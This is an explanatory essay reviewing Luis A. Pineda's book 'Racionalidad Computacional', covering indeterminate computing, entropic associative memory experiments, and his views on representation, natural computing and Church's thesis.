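# "Racionalidad Computacional": Luis Alberto Pineda Cortés's book on computation, intelligence and rationality

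## What is the book, who is it for and how has it been received?

*Racionalidad Computacional* (2021), or "Computational Rationality", is a Spanish-language book by the Mexican computer scientist Luis Alberto Pineda Cortés, who signs most of his papers as Luis A. Pineda. It is about how computing machines think and decide, and how far human and animal minds work the same way. Pineda starts from free will. In his view, a decision is real only if things could have gone otherwise, so neither the world nor the mind that decides can be fully determined. The standard theory of computing doesn't allow for this, because its central model, which the British mathematician Alan Turing presented in 1936, always does the same thing with the same input. Pineda therefore proposes a more general kind of computing that includes chance, and suggests that it describes brains better than Turing's model does.

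The Academia Mexicana de Computación, the country's academy of computing, published the first edition in 2021. It has eleven chapters and a little over 200 pages. A research grant (project IN112819) from the National Autonomous University of Mexico (UNAM), where Pineda works, paid for the printing. *LUIS ALBERTO PINEDA CORTES*, UNAM's record of his posts, papers and grants, lists only one award to him from that grant programme for 2019 to 2021. That award was for research on inference in service robots, and it is probably the one that paid for the printing.

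The chapters fall into three parts. Chapters 1 to 4 cover the original programme of artificial intelligence, in which researchers wrote programs that manipulate symbols by rules to play chess, prove theorems or store facts. Pineda raises what he acknowledges is an old objection, that these programs have no contact with the world through perception and action. In chapters 5 to 8 he gives his own answer, which consists of a conjecture about communication and decisions, the new form of computing, a memory system that uses it, and an account of what makes a physical process a computation. In chapters 9 to 11 he combines these pieces into a cognitive architecture, a plan of how perception, memory, thought and action work together, and applies it to natural minds and to the question of what it is to be rational.

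### The author

Pineda holds a senior research post at IIMAS, UNAM's institute for research in applied mathematics and systems. He took his doctorate at the University of Edinburgh, according to *DIRECTORIO*, the institute's staff directory. IIMAS's *Publicaciones*, a list of his papers, includes several early ones from 1988 on GRAFLOG, a system for understanding drawings through natural language, and later ones on diagrams, spoken dialogue and a corpus of recorded Mexican Spanish. His group at IIMAS later built Golem, a series of service robots.

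The book draws on about three decades of this work. In the acknowledgements, Pineda Cortés says it was first inspired by his research on proofs that people discover with diagrams, such as proofs of Pythagoras's theorem, in which conceptual reasoning and perception are hard to separate. The robots provided working examples for the first part. Golem-III ran both the cycle of everyday inference in chapter 3 and the knowledge base in chapter 4. The central ideas of the second part, the newest in the book, date from a sabbatical at the Technical University of Vienna in 2011, ten years before the book was published.

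Pineda had also been president of the Academia Mexicana de Computación, which published the book. The masthead of the Academy's 2017 survey of computing research in Mexico, *La Computación en México por Especialidades Académicas*, lists him in that role. By 2021 he was no longer on its board.

### Who it is for

Pineda does not say in the preface who the book is for, so one has to infer it from how he writes. The early chapters require very little mathematics. He introduces the growth of the search space in chess with the legend of the inventor who asked a king for one grain of wheat on the first square of the board and twice as many on each square after that, more than 18 quintillion grains in all. He explains diagnosis with the example of a puddle outside someone's front door. He says he gives only the intuitive idea of minimax, the classic procedure by which a program picks a move on the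 assumption that the opponent will reply as well as possible. He explains most technical terms, often giving the English equivalent beside the Spanish.

Pineda Cortés also uses classroom-style exercises, inviting readers to design the table of instructions by which a Turing Machine adds two numbers and to check that the addition takes fewer steps on squared paper than on a single line. His wife and a brother read the text closely, another brother and several friends gave their impressions, and students commented on the first draft.

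The book gets harder from chapter 5, which introduces logarithms and a bell curve. In chapter 6, Pineda distinguishes kinds of non-deterministic automata with little explanation beyond a reference to textbooks, so readers who don't know the term won't learn it there. He probably wrote for educated Spanish speakers in any field who are curious about minds and machines, and for students of computing and cognitive science, who are likely to get more out of the later chapters. He included the full text among the readings for a course in 2024.

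### Reception

A limited web search found no independent review of the book, report of a launch, or notice from UNAM or the Academy. The only published opinions found are recommendations on the cover from two Mexican computer scientists, Christian Lemaitre and Enrique Sucar.

Lemaitre calls it a work of great depth and scope. Pineda makes Turing's deterministic computing a special case of something random, and Lemaitre compares this to the way Ludwig Boltzmann and Josiah Willard Gibbs generalised Newton's mechanics into statistical mechanics. This is very high praise, but the comparison concerns only the form of the two theories, whereas statistical mechanics was accepted because it agreed with measurements of heat and gases. Sucar is more measured. He praises the novelty of approaching rationality from computation and promises the reader an enjoyable journey. He also calls the limits of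 artificial intelligence a controversial subject, but he doesn't apply the word to what Pineda writes about them.

In the acknowledgements, Pineda Cortés thanks both men for a rigorous review of the first draft, which helped him to redefine the book's direction and scope, and for comments on the final version. Both had also sat with him on the board of the Academia Mexicana de Computación, whose records show that in 2017 Sucar was vice-president and Lemaitre was one of the secretaries. Sucar had written papers with Pineda as far back as 1996. They knew the manuscript far better than a newspaper critic would have, but because they were colleagues who had helped to shape it, their praise should count only as a recommendation.

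Citations do not help much either. UNAM takes its counts from Web of Science and Scopus, which cover journals far better than Spanish-language books, and it gives none for this one. The counts for the related journal papers are small. "An entropic associative memory" (2021), which presented Pineda and two colleagues' memory system to an international readership, has nine or ten citations depending on the index. Work on the system has continued. The same record contains six further papers about it up to 2026, two master's theses and a grant that runs to the end of 2026, but all of this comes from Pineda, his students and his collaborators.

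Ideas from the more philosophical half of the book later appeared in English. Pineda took up the theme of chapter 8 in *The mode of computing* (2024), published in *Cognitive Systems Research*, and returned to it in a preprint, *Representation and Interpretation in Artificial and Natural Computing* (2025). The journal article is a better test than the book of whether outside referees find the ideas worth publishing. Pineda is clearly well regarded in Mexico. When UNAM's centre for complexity sciences began a series of meetings on current topics, it had him open the first with a lecture on Turing, ChatGPT and the promises of AI, according to the centre's news service, C3 (2023).

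### The Turing Machine

Almost everything in the book depends on a few ideas from the theory of computing and the theory of communication. The first is the Turing Machine, an abstract model that consists of a tape, a scanner and a control. The tape is an endless row of cells, each holding one symbol or a blank. The scanner sits over one cell at a time, where it can read, erase or write a symbol, and it can move one cell to the left or right. The control is always in one of a finite number of states. For each combination of state and scanned symbol, a table gives one operation and the next state. The computation ends when the control reaches a halting state.

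Pineda Cortés uses the sum 236 + 427 as his example. At the start the tape holds the strings "236" and "427" with a blank between them, and at the end it holds "663". The steps are easier to follow if one swaps the tape for squared paper and lets the scanner move up and down as well, which is how children learn to add:

1. The scanner starts on the 6 of 236, at the top right. The control goes into a state that stands for "6", and the scanner moves down.
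2. It is now on the 7 of 427. The control goes into a state that stands for "6 and 7", and the scanner moves down again, to a blank cell.
3. The table has the scanner write a 3 there, and the control goes into a state that stands for a carried 1. The scanner moves to the top of the next column on the left.
4. In that column 3, 2 and the carried 1 make 6, with nothing to carry. In the last column 2 and 4 make 6. The bottom row now holds 663.

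The control's state is its only memory between one cell and the next, so a simple design for this sum has twenty states for step 1 alone, one for each digit from 0 to 9 with a carried 1 and one for each without. Nothing in the table refers to numbers, either. The symbols are shapes that people interpret, so the string "111" means three if one is counting strokes, seven in binary and a hundred and eleven in decimal.

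Turing also saw that one can write any such table as a string of symbols on the tape of another machine. A single Universal Machine, the theoretical model of every programmable computer, can then do the work of all the others by reading a table and following it.

### Functions, relations and the halting problem

By convention, a Turing Machine computes a function. A function assigns each member of one set, its arguments, at most one member of another, its values. Addition is a function because any two numbers, such as 236 and 427, have only one sum. A function is total if every argument has a value and partial if some have none. Division is partial because no number can be divided by zero.

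A relation, unlike a function, may give one argument several values. Pineda illustrates the difference with tables. In a table for chess, each column is a position, each row is a move, and marks show what a player will play in each position. If no column has more than one mark, the table is a function, and a player following it has no choice to make. If any column has more than one, the table is a relation, and something has to determine which of the marked moves to play. Ordinary computers routinely handle relations, for instance by working through the possible answers in a fixed order. In Pineda's alternative, Relational-Indeterminate Computing, the machine picks one of the values at random.

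There are functions that no Turing Machine can compute. The best-known example concerns whether a machine will stop with an answer or run for ever, which would be useful to know in advance. The function *h* takes the description of a machine *m* and an input *n*, and its value is "yes" if *m* halts on *n* and "no" if it does not. The halting problem is to find a machine *H* that computes *h* in every case. Pineda Cortés states that *H* does not exist and refers the reader to a textbook for the reason, but the usual proof is short enough to give here.

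Suppose that *H* does exist. Then one can build a machine *D* that takes the description of any machine, uses *H* to determine whether that machine halts when given its own description, and does the opposite: *D* runs for ever if *H* answers "yes" and halts if *H* answers "no". Now give *D* its own description. If *D* halts, *H* must have answered "no", and if *D* runs for ever, *H* must have answered "yes". *H* is wrong in both cases, so it cannot exist.

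Pineda oddly describes the ideal machine as working at infinite speed, so that the output appears the moment the computation starts. He remarks that an omniscient being would then have no trouble with the halting problem. Textbook theory sets no limit on the number of steps, but it does not need infinite speed. The difference matters because, with an instantaneous machine, anyone could tell whether a computation halts by checking whether the machine had stopped.

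The halting problem is distinct from determinism, the feature of Turing's model that troubles Pineda most. No general method can predict whether a machine will halt, but a machine that never halts follows its table just as strictly as one that adds 236 and 427, and every step is fixed beforehand. Pineda objects to both features, though only determinism bears on free will, and he says that his own form of computing uses only minimal algorithms that always finish.

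### Entropy

To say how much a world or a mind leaves open, Pineda needs a measure, and he borrows it from the American mathematician Claude Shannon's theory of communication. Shannon's idea was that a message is informative to the degree that the event it reports was improbable. If an event *x* has probability *p(x)*, the ideal length of the message that reports it is −log₂ *p(x)* bits. A certain event has probability 1 and needs a message of length zero, since there is nothing to report. Entropy is the average length of the messages, with each event weighted by how often it happens:

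*s* = −Σ *p(xᵢ)* log₂ *p(xᵢ)*

Entropy is lower when the outcome is easier to predict. A fair coin lands heads or tails with probability ½ each, and either result takes 1 bit to report, so its entropy is 1 bit. If a coin lands heads nine times in ten, heads is expected and takes only about 0.15 bits to report, while tails is surprising and takes about 3.32. The entropy is the average, 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32, or about 0.47 bits. A coin with two heads has an entropy of zero.

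The formula depends only on probabilities, so a fair toss to decide who washes up has the same entropy, 1 bit, as a fair toss to decide who goes to prison. Pineda Cortés does not always keep probability separate from importance. His example of an informative message is the news that a pandemic will break out tomorrow, which is both improbable and important. He also treats entropy as a measure of the effort that a community puts into communicating. He regards such points as either explicit in Shannon's work or direct consequences of it. Shannon did link improbability to message length, but a community's total effort also depends on how many messages people send and by what means, and the formula includes neither.

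When Pineda says that the Turing Machine has zero entropy, he means that anyone who knows the input and the machine's transition table can work out each step. For a given argument, the function has only one value, with probability 1, so its entropy by Shannon's formula is zero bits. The output can still be hard to guess without knowing the input, since a deterministic program that is given a series of coin tosses may produce output as unpredictable as the tosses.

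## How does Pineda's indeterminate computing work, and what have its memory experiments shown?

Relational-Indeterminate Computing works on tables like the one for chess moves, with a column for each argument and a row for each value, and picks at random among the marks in a column. So far Pineda has used it to build a memory, and the experimental evidence for the idea comes from tests of that memory.

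### Computational entropy and the three operations

Computational entropy measures how much a relation leaves open. For a relation with *n* arguments, in which argument *i* has *μᵢ* possible values, Pineda Cortés defines it as:

*e* = −(1/*n*) Σ log₂(1/*μᵢ*)

An argument with one value contributes 0 bits, one with two values 1 bit, and one with four values 2 bits. An argument with no value also contributes 0 bits, since there is nothing to choose. The entropy is the average over all the arguments. A function has at most one value for each argument, so its entropy is zero. The formula agrees with Shannon's if all the marked values in a column are equally likely.

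The machine has three operations:

1. Abstraction merges two tables. A cell in the new table has a mark if it had one in either of the old ones.
2. Inclusion tests whether one table fits inside another. The test fails if even one marked cell of the smaller table is blank in the larger.
3. Reduction takes a function as a cue and first checks that it fits inside the table. If it does, the machine draws one marked value from each column at random, favouring values near the cue's. If it doesn't, there is no result.

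The book's example has two arguments, *a₁* and *a₂*, and two values, *v₁* and *v₂*. The function *f₁* gives *v₁* for *a₁* and *v₂* for *a₂*, and *f₂* does the reverse. Merging them marks all four cells of the table. Each column then has two marks, so the entropy is 1 bit. The table now also contains two total functions that nobody stored, one that gives *v₁* for both arguments and one that gives *v₂* for both. In general, a table with entropy *e* and *n* arguments contains 2ᵉⁿ total functions, here 2² = 4.

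The table doesn't show which functions were stored in it, because storing the other two would produce the same four marks. Pineda Cortés sees the extra functions as a benefit and compares recognising them to a trained classifier recognising examples that were not in its training data. But in an example this small the table is full, so every possible function passes the inclusion test, which makes the test useless.

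The entropy trade-off is meant to describe the useful range between an empty table and a full one. Pineda (2020) writes in *Entropy, Computing and Rationality* that a machine with very low entropy is almost fully determined, and that at very high entropy its information is so confused that it can't compute anything. At moderate entropy, it can behave in several ways and still work. A nearly empty memory table should therefore accept only very precise cues and return something very close to them, while a nearly full one should accept almost any cue and return something that may look quite different.

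### How the memory stores a picture

Pineda, Fuentes and Morales (2021), in *An entropic associative memory*, tested the idea on handwritten digits. Their system has a separate table, or associative memory register, for each digit from 0 to 9, and it handles a picture as follows:

1. An encoder, which is a neural network with three convolutional layers, turns the picture's 784 pixels into 64 numbers, called features.
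2. The system rounds each feature to one of a fixed number of levels, such as 32. The picture is now a function with 64 arguments, and it fits in a table with 64 columns and 32 rows.
3. To store the picture, the system merges this function into the table for the right digit. The experimenters choose the table, because the system has no mechanism of its own for doing so.
4. To recognise a new picture, the system runs the inclusion test on all ten tables. If none of them accepts the cue, it rejects the picture. If several do, it chooses the table with the lowest entropy.
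5. To retrieve a picture, the system draws a new function near the cue from the chosen table. A second neural network, the decoder, turns the 64 values back into pixels.

The table operations are simple enough that suitable hardware could do each in two or three steps, working on all the cells at once. The experiments simulated this on a desktop computer with a graphics card.

### The experiments on digits

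The pictures came from MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 handwritten digits. The researchers used 57% of them to train the networks, 33% to fill the tables and 10% for testing, which gives each table about 2,300 pictures. They repeated the experiment ten times, rotating the pictures among the three groups. They measured precision, the share of accepted pictures that really belong to the class, and recall, the share of the class's pictures that the table accepts.

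The first experiment varied the number of rows from 1 to 512, doubling it each time. With one row, all values fall in the same place and every table accepts everything, so recall is 100% and precision is 10%, which is each digit's share of the test data. Precision improved as rows were added and was "very satisfactory" from 32 rows up, while recall stayed high until the grid became too fine. Tables of 32 and 64 rows did about equally well, so the researchers used 32 in most later work. The text gives exact precision and recall only for one row, and graphs show the other results. The journal published an author correction to Pineda and colleagues' article later the same year, which anyone reading values off the graphs should also consult.

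In the second experiment, each table held two digits, 0 with 1, 2 with 3 and so on. The results were similar, though the entropy was higher. In the third, the researchers returned to one digit per table and filled the 32-row tables gradually. The entropies below come from the figures in Pineda Cortés's book. The other two columns follow from the size of the collection and the entropy formula.

| Share of the storage pictures | Pictures per digit (approx.) | Entropy (bits) | Typical marked cells per column, out of 32 |
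|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 23 | 1.7 | 3 |
| 4% | 92 | 2.3 | 5 |
| 16% | 370 | 2.8 | 7 |
| 64% | 1,480 | 3.2 | 9 |
| 100% | 2,310 | 3.3 | 10 |

When the tables held few pictures, precision was very high, but recall was very low because the tables rejected most genuine digits. As the tables filled up, recall rose quickly and precision fell only slightly.

The book's text gives the entropy of the full 32-row table as 3.1 bits, but its figures show 3.3. The lower number is probably left over from an earlier version of the work. *An Entropic Associative Memory* (Pineda, Fuentes and Morales, 2020), the preprint of the 2021 article, gives the same values as the book's text, 3.1 bits for 32 rows and 3.8 for 64, but for networks trained differently. The discussion in the 2021 article repeats the sentence without the numbers. For the experiments in the book, 3.3 is therefore the better value.

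A bigger problem is that entropy alone doesn't explain the results. A one-row table and a 32-row table holding a single picture both have zero entropy, but the first accepts every cue and the second rejects nearly all of them. In the first experiment, the tables with the most rows had the highest entropy and began to reject genuine digits, even though high entropy is supposed to make a memory accept too much. How full the columns are seems to be a better guide. The one-row table has full columns, while a 512-row table has many gaps despite its high entropy.

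The trade-off makes more sense for a table of fixed size, where entropy does rise as the columns fill up. But even the fullest tables in the third experiment kept their high precision, so none reached the level of entropy that causes confusion. Pineda and colleagues expect that noisy data would raise a table's entropy to that level.

### Retrieving whole and half-covered digits

In the fourth experiment, the researchers compared retrieved pictures with their cues, but only by eye. The retrieved digits mostly looked good and began to get worse at around 3.0 bits. For the main figure, the researchers chose examples that the memory had recognised both at its emptiest and at its fullest, so the figure shows what retrieval can do when recognition succeeds and is little evidence of how it performs on average.

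They also showed digits that the memory rejected at every level, including an 8 that looks like the Greek letter gamma and a 9 that could be an *a*. Without the memory, the encoder and decoder turned these into a 7 and a 0. Pineda and colleagues count this in the memory's favour, because it gave no answer where the networks gave a wrong one. That may well be better, but both images are real digits from the collection, so rejecting them was also a mistake by the experiment's own measure.

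The fifth experiment covered the top half of each digit or laid vertical bars across it. The book adds tests with the bottom half covered and with horizontal bars. The memory rejected most of these pictures, because all 64 features have to pass the inclusion test. If each feature of a genuine digit had a 99% chance of passing, independently of the others, only 53% of the digits would pass. Allowing one failure would raise that to 87%, and allowing two would raise it to 97%.

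The researchers therefore relaxed the test to let one, two or three features fail, which raised recall and lowered precision. With three failures allowed, the memory retrieved a half-covered 2 as a 2, a 6 and perhaps a 4 at different levels of entropy, and an 8 as an 8 and a 6. Pineda and colleagues reasonably suggest that a larger system could use context to choose between these results, but they did not build one.

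### How much do the neural networks contribute?

Much of the system's ability to tell digits apart probably comes from the encoder. The researchers trained it on about 40,000 labelled digits, together with a decoder and a classifier that learned to name the digits, and then removed the classifier. This training favoured features that distinguish the ten digits, before the tables had stored anything.

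The best evidence comes from comparing the 2020 preprint with the 2021 article. For the preprint, Pineda and colleagues trained the decoder separately from the encoder and classifier. Retrieved pictures resembled their cues up to an entropy of about 2 bits, and beyond that the similarity was "quite random". For the article, they trained the networks together, and the pictures stayed good up to about 3 bits. The three table operations were the same in both versions. Pineda and colleagues had concluded in the preprint that retrieval is by nature much harder than recognition, as it is for people, but most of that difficulty disappeared once the networks were better.

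Morales, Hernández and colleagues (2022), in *Entropic Associative Memory for Manuscript Symbols*, acknowledge that the memory's performance depends on these networks. Pineda Cortés calls neural networks a contingency of current technology, and another method could in principle produce the features. But the digit experiments lack obvious controls, such as tables filled with raw pixels or a simple program that finds the closest stored example using the same 64 features. Without such controls, it is unclear how much of the result is due to the tables.

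The tables do have a practical advantage, since storing another picture only means marking some cells, with no retraining. However, the encoder had already trained on all ten digits. It would be more impressive if the memory could learn a kind of symbol new to the encoder.

### Comparison with Hopfield networks

The main rival in the book is the Hopfield network, an associative memory that the American physicist John Hopfield presented in 1982. It stores patterns in the strengths of the connections between its units. The network is like a landscape with a pit for each stored pattern. A cue is like a stone that lands on a slope and rolls to the bottom of a pit, and the pattern there is the answer.

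Pineda and colleagues claim two main advantages over this design. Their memory can reject a cue directly, whereas a Hopfield network settles on the nearest stored pattern even if the cue is unlike any of them. Their memory also constructs new objects instead of reproducing old ones as a Hopfield network does.

The point about rejection is fair for the basic Hopfield network, but not for neural networks in general. A designer can have a classifier give no answer when its highest score is low, or have an autoencoder (an encoder and decoder together) reject any picture it reproduces badly. Research on such methods is known as out-of-distribution detection. The 2021 article's comparison with an autoencoder is weak because that autoencoder has no such check. The article also doesn't test the memory on letters or other non-digit pictures, although each table must reject the other nine digits.

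The memory's ability to reject cues is also limited, because it accepts any cue whose features each match some stored picture, even if no single picture had them all. Morales and colleagues describe one 64-row table that held 772 pictures on average and had an entropy of 4.5 bits. It contained about 22.6⁶⁴ functions, or roughly 5 × 10⁸⁶. They present this number as capacity and compare it with the Hopfield network's limit of about 0.15 patterns per unit. But the Hopfield limit refers to patterns that the network can store and retrieve, while almost none of the 10⁸⁶ functions were ever stored. A completely full table would contain even more functions but would be useless as a memory, because it would accept every cue.

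Other associative memories can also construct new objects. In a thesis on the Willshaw network, an associative memory from 1969, Simas stored MNIST pictures together with their labels and used a single model to retrieve, classify and generate digits. Basic Hopfield networks can also settle on patterns that nobody stored. Hopfield researchers usually treat these as errors, while Morales and colleagues treat the equivalent in their memory as a space for imagination. The right description depends on whether the new patterns are any good, and so far people have judged that only by looking at the pictures.

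The search in a standard Hopfield network always ends. Connections are symmetric and units change one at a time, so every change lowers a quantity called energy, and there are only finitely many states. One objection from Pineda and colleagues, that the halting problem prevents anyone from knowing in advance whether the search will end, is therefore wrong. The more serious objection is that the search may end at the wrong pattern.

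### Letters, speech sounds and photographs

Morales and colleagues moved on from digits to EMNIST, which includes letters. They used 47 classes with 2,800 examples each and larger networks, with ten convolutional layers in the encoder. Tables of 64 and 128 rows worked best. This time the results showed both ends of the trade-off. Precision and recall in the 64-row tables balanced best with 64% of the storage pictures, and beyond that recall kept rising while precision fell. The best entropy was also higher than for digits, at about 4.5 bits, so the "moderate" level has to be found for each task.

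The researchers then merged capitals and small letters into 36 classes, and performance was about the same. The memory could retrieve a capital from a small letter and vice versa, a simple case of hetero-associative retrieval, in which the cue and the result are different kinds of object. The researchers had to put both forms of a letter in the same table, but they did not have to store them as a pair. Recall for half-covered letters was still very low, even when up to three features were allowed to fail.

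Another weakness of the original tables is that a mark made by one odd picture counts as much as a mark made by a thousand typical ones. In *Weighted entropic associative memory and phonetic learning*, Pineda and Morales (2022) used a version with weighted cells to store speech sounds. *Entropic associative memory for real world images* (2024) extends the memory to the small colour photographs of the CIFAR-10 collection and explains how the weights work. Each cell counts how many stored objects have used it. A feature of the cue passes only if the count in its cell reaches a chosen fraction of the average for the marked cells in that column. A second threshold applies to the cue as a whole, and a third setting determines how many features may fail.

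This version calculates Shannon entropy from the counts in each column, then averages it across the columns. The original formula gives a column with two marked cells 1 bit of entropy, however often each cell has been used. The new measure gives about 0.47 bits if one cell has been used nine times and the other once.

The weighted memory has several settings that its designers must choose, and the choice affects how well it performs. *On the multi-objective hyperparameter optimization of the weighted entropic associative memory* describes tests of two automatic methods for choosing settings that improve both precision and recall. The tests used digits, written characters and the sounds of Mexican Spanish. The tuned versions consistently did better than the baseline, and the speech sounds gained the most. Some of the weaknesses in earlier results may therefore have come from poor settings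 rather than from the tables themselves. The weighted memory also rejects cues with the help of tuned thresholds, much as an ordinary neural network can.

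## What are computation and representation, and can a machine understand?

When Pineda's memory system retrieves a digit, it produces a grid of pixels, and a person looking at the grid sees a 6. Pineda (2021) uses "representation" for both the grid and what the person sees in it. In the first sense, a representation is a physical pattern, such as a string of symbols on a tape, that a machine can transform by rules. In the second, it is the mental object that arises when someone interprets the pattern, drawing on their beliefs, wishes and knowledge of the situation. Pineda holds that computers have representations only in the first sense.

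### Symbols and their readers

AI researchers often divide systems into symbolic and sub-symbolic ones. A symbolic system stores knowledge as statements that people can read, such as "birds fly". A sub-symbolic system, such as a neural network, stores it in thousands or billions of numbers that mean little individually.

Pineda thinks this division depends on the reader. A Turing Machine does the same thing with the string "111" whether people read it as 3, 7 or 111, and it uses the same basic operations on a logical sentence as on the numbers in a network. His example is a program in Fortran, an early programming language. A programmer can read the original text, but almost no one can understand the compiled version, which the computer runs. One could call the original symbolic and the compiled version sub-symbolic, although they are the same program.

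But symbolic and sub-symbolic systems also differ in ways that don't depend on a reader. If a program stores each fact in its own place, an engineer can delete one and leave the others intact, but if the facts overlap, deleting one damages the rest. An engineer can tell which kind a program is by changing parts of it and watching what happens.

### The mode of computing

The American computer scientist Allen Newell described a computer as a stack of levels, with physics at the bottom, then circuits, then symbols and software, and knowledge at the top. Newell thought the knowledge belonged to the machine, but Pineda places it in the human mind. He also broadens the level just below knowledge into what he calls the mode of computing. The mode of computing is the physical process, artificial or natural, that leads from the argument of a function or relation to its value.

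The Turing Machine's mode is algorithmic. Pineda's other examples include his own random tables, analogue computers and quantum computers. He calls the term "quantum algorithm" informal because he considers quantum computers a kind of analogue machine. This classification is wrong for the standard design, which follows a discrete, exactly specified sequence of operations and can be simulated by an ordinary computer given enough time.

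In his 2024 journal article on the subject, Pineda writes that "there is no computation without representation and interpretation", so a physical process alone is not a computation. He regards computing and interpreting as two aspects of one phenomenon. The book gives the example of the flip-flop, a small circuit that can be on or off. It works the same way in a computer's memory and in a radio, but only the computer is a system whose results people interpret.

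It follows that if all interpreters disappeared, computers would keep running as ordinary machinery, like pumps. The chip that controls a car engine runs a program that calculates how much fuel to inject, and nobody reads the results. Pineda classes control systems as machinery that people use but do not interpret, so this chip would not be computing. More strangely, the same chip running the same program would start to compute if a mechanic plugged in a screen to read the results.

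The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini avoids this problem by defining computation without reference to meaning. In *Physical Computation* (2015), he defines a computing system as a mechanism whose function is to transform inputs according to a rule. The rule depends only on differences between parts of the input, such as high and low voltages, and would work equally well with gears or beads. The engine chip meets this definition with or without a screen, but a stomach does not, because digestion depends on the chemistry of the food.

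Piccinini's definition weakens Pineda's main argument for needing an interpreter. Pineda argues that without one, hearts, stomachs, thermostats and even the universe would count as computers, and the word would lose its meaning. *Alan Turing's Legacy* and similar works do take a similarly broad view, treating computation as a feature of the natural world, and *Computing Nature* (2012) describes nature as a network of networks of computational processes. But Piccinini can exclude stomachs without requiring an interpreter. Pineda could reply that a machine's function comes from its designers, so minds are still involved. Even so, the machine could compute without anyone interpreting each result.

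### Cognition without representation

Some researchers want to explain minds without representations. The roboticist Rodney Brooks built robots that link sensing closely to movement and do not rely on a central model of the world. The related movements of embodied cognition and enactivism explain the mind through the body's interaction with its surroundings.

Pineda has two replies. The first is that these movements describe the mind but propose no machine that could produce it. Researchers must then either give up the idea that the mind computes or extend Turing's model, and he chooses to extend it. This will not persuade anyone who thinks the mind is not a computer, since they have no reason to look for such a machine.

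He also replies that removing representations altogether means removing experience and consciousness. That may be a fair criticism of the most radical positions, but many enactivists put lived experience at the centre of their work. They reject inner pictures of the world but accept that living creatures consciously experience it. Pineda allows for a similar view, in which the brain's activity is the interpreting and there are no separate mental objects. He thinks this may be simpler than a view that includes them.

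### Natural computing

*Alan Turing's Legacy* (2012) uses "natural computing" in its usual broad sense, covering methods inspired by nature, simulations of natural phenomena, and computing with materials such as DNA. Pineda uses the term only for what brains would do if mental processes are computations. A person interprets what an artificial computer computes, but in natural computing the same individual does both. Pineda proposes that natural computing began when living things first made interpretations, and that experience is its manifestation.

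If a pattern in the brain needs an interpreter, that interpreter seems to need another inside it, and so on. Pineda can stop this regress by saying either that mental contents need no further interpretation, because having them in mind is already being conscious of them, or that the brain's operations on its patterns are themselves the interpretation. Neither answer explains which physical property makes a process an interpretation.

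Pineda acknowledges that he doesn't know the brain's mode of computing. He suspects that the brain networks responsible for alertness, orientation and deliberate attention play a central part, and even that animals without them have no experience. Finding the mode, he writes, would amount to solving the "hard problem" of consciousness, which is to explain why physical activity comes with experience. He had already warned in 2020 that mental algorithms are a productive metaphor, but that nobody can take them literally until someone specifies this mode.

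Pineda has also become more cautious about natural computing. In an early version of the journal article, first posted in 2019, he states that brains carry it out. In the 2024 version he adds "in case it does exist". By 2025, he writes that if the brain has no such mode of computing, the mind is not a computational process. This concession is sensible, but it leaves natural computing as a research programme rather than an explanation of the mind.

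Dodig-Crnkovic argues that all of nature computes, but that consciousness is a particular process of integrating information that evolved in organisms with nervous systems. This account separates computing from experience, which Pineda links. One can therefore drop Pineda's link without concluding that stones are conscious.

### Brain entropy

Pineda's most testable idea about natural computing is that the brain areas that compute have moderate entropy. He relies on studies that used functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks blood oxygen in small blocks of the brain as a rough sign of activity. For each block, researchers calculate "sample entropy", a measure of how irregular the signal is. They find pairs of short stretches that nearly match and calculate the share that still match one measurement later. Sample entropy is minus the natural logarithm of that share. If 80% of the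 pairs still match, the entropy is about 0.22, and if only 20% do, it is about 1.61.

The studies Pineda cites found lower entropy at rest in the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, than in the rest of the brain. Entropy fell further in visual and motor areas when people did tasks that used them. People with higher IQs, however, had higher entropy at rest. Pineda explains these results with the entropy trade-off, in which a resting brain needs enough entropy to be flexible and a working brain needs less so that it can focus.

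Pineda concludes that regions of the neocortex are "entropic machines" and so not Turing Machines, but the scans cannot show this. Sample entropy measures how well a signal's past predicts its next value, and a fully deterministic program that generates random-looking numbers would score high. Pineda's computational entropy measures how many outputs are possible for one input. Measuring that in a brain would require putting it in exactly the same state many times and seeing whether it did different things. Pineda admits that the measure may be very crude, and that scientists have no agreed definition of a brain state.

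His predictions are still useful, because most of them say which of two measurements should be higher:

| Comparison | Pineda's prediction |
|---|---|
| Concrete and abstract thinking | Entropy falls further from its resting level in concrete thinking |
| Problems in symbols and problems in diagrams | Entropy falls further with symbols |
| Long-term and working memory | Long-term memory has higher entropy at rest |
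| Species with more and less developed brains | More developed brains have lower entropy at rest |
| Mental disorders | Entropy is abnormally low in obsessive-compulsive disorder and abnormally high in attention deficit disorder |

Other predictions are weaker. Pineda expects intelligence to rise with entropy up to a best level and then fall, but he does not say what that level is, so data showing a rise, a fall, or a rise followed by a fall could all fit. He also expects older brain structures to have high entropy and automatic control functions to have very low entropy. The brainstem is an old structure that controls breathing and heartbeat, so it should apparently have both high and very low entropy. In the studies he cites, it is among the regions with higher entropy than the neocortex.

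### Does Pineda's model go beyond the Turing Machine?

Pineda presents the Turing Machine as a special case of his own model, with zero entropy. This is true in the sense that every function is also a relation, but it does not mean the new model can compute anything a Turing Machine cannot. His experiments cannot show whether it can, because they ran on an ordinary computer that simulated the random choices. Pineda accepts that decisions in such a simulation are predetermined and that only a physically random device would change this.

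Computer scientists had studied random machines long before Pineda's book. In 1936 Turing described machines with a choice of next steps, and in 1950 he discussed adding a random element. In 1956 Shannon and three colleagues proved that access to fair coin tosses does not let a machine reliably compute any function that an ordinary Turing Machine cannot. Pineda sets earlier random methods aside because one can treat the random number as a hidden argument of a function, but the same is true of the random draws in his own tables. Physical randomness would make his machine unpredictable, which matters for his view of free will, but it would not let the machine compute more functions.

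His other challenge is to Church's thesis, named after the American logician Alonzo Church. The thesis is that a Turing Machine can calculate anything a person could calculate by following fixed rules, given unlimited time and paper. Pineda rightly distinguishes this from much stronger claims that Turing's results do not establish, such as that a Turing Machine can simulate any physical system or any brain.

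His argument against the thesis itself uses tables. In the 2024 article, Pineda considers functions with four possible arguments and seven possible values. Each argument can have one of the seven values or none, so there are 8⁴ = 4,096 functions. One of them assigns the first, second, fourth and seventh values to the four arguments in order, and Pineda labels it 1247. He counts in base 8 from 0000, the function with no values, so 1247 is the 680th function in the list.

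Anyone can compute any of these functions by finding the right column in its table and reading off the marked value. Pineda accepts that this is an algorithm, though a trivial one, and that Church's thesis therefore holds for every finite function. But he suggests that some finite functions may have so little structure that they have no "non-trivial" algorithm. If someone found such a function, anyone could still compute it from a table, but he thinks the thesis would then fail in a "non-trivial sense".

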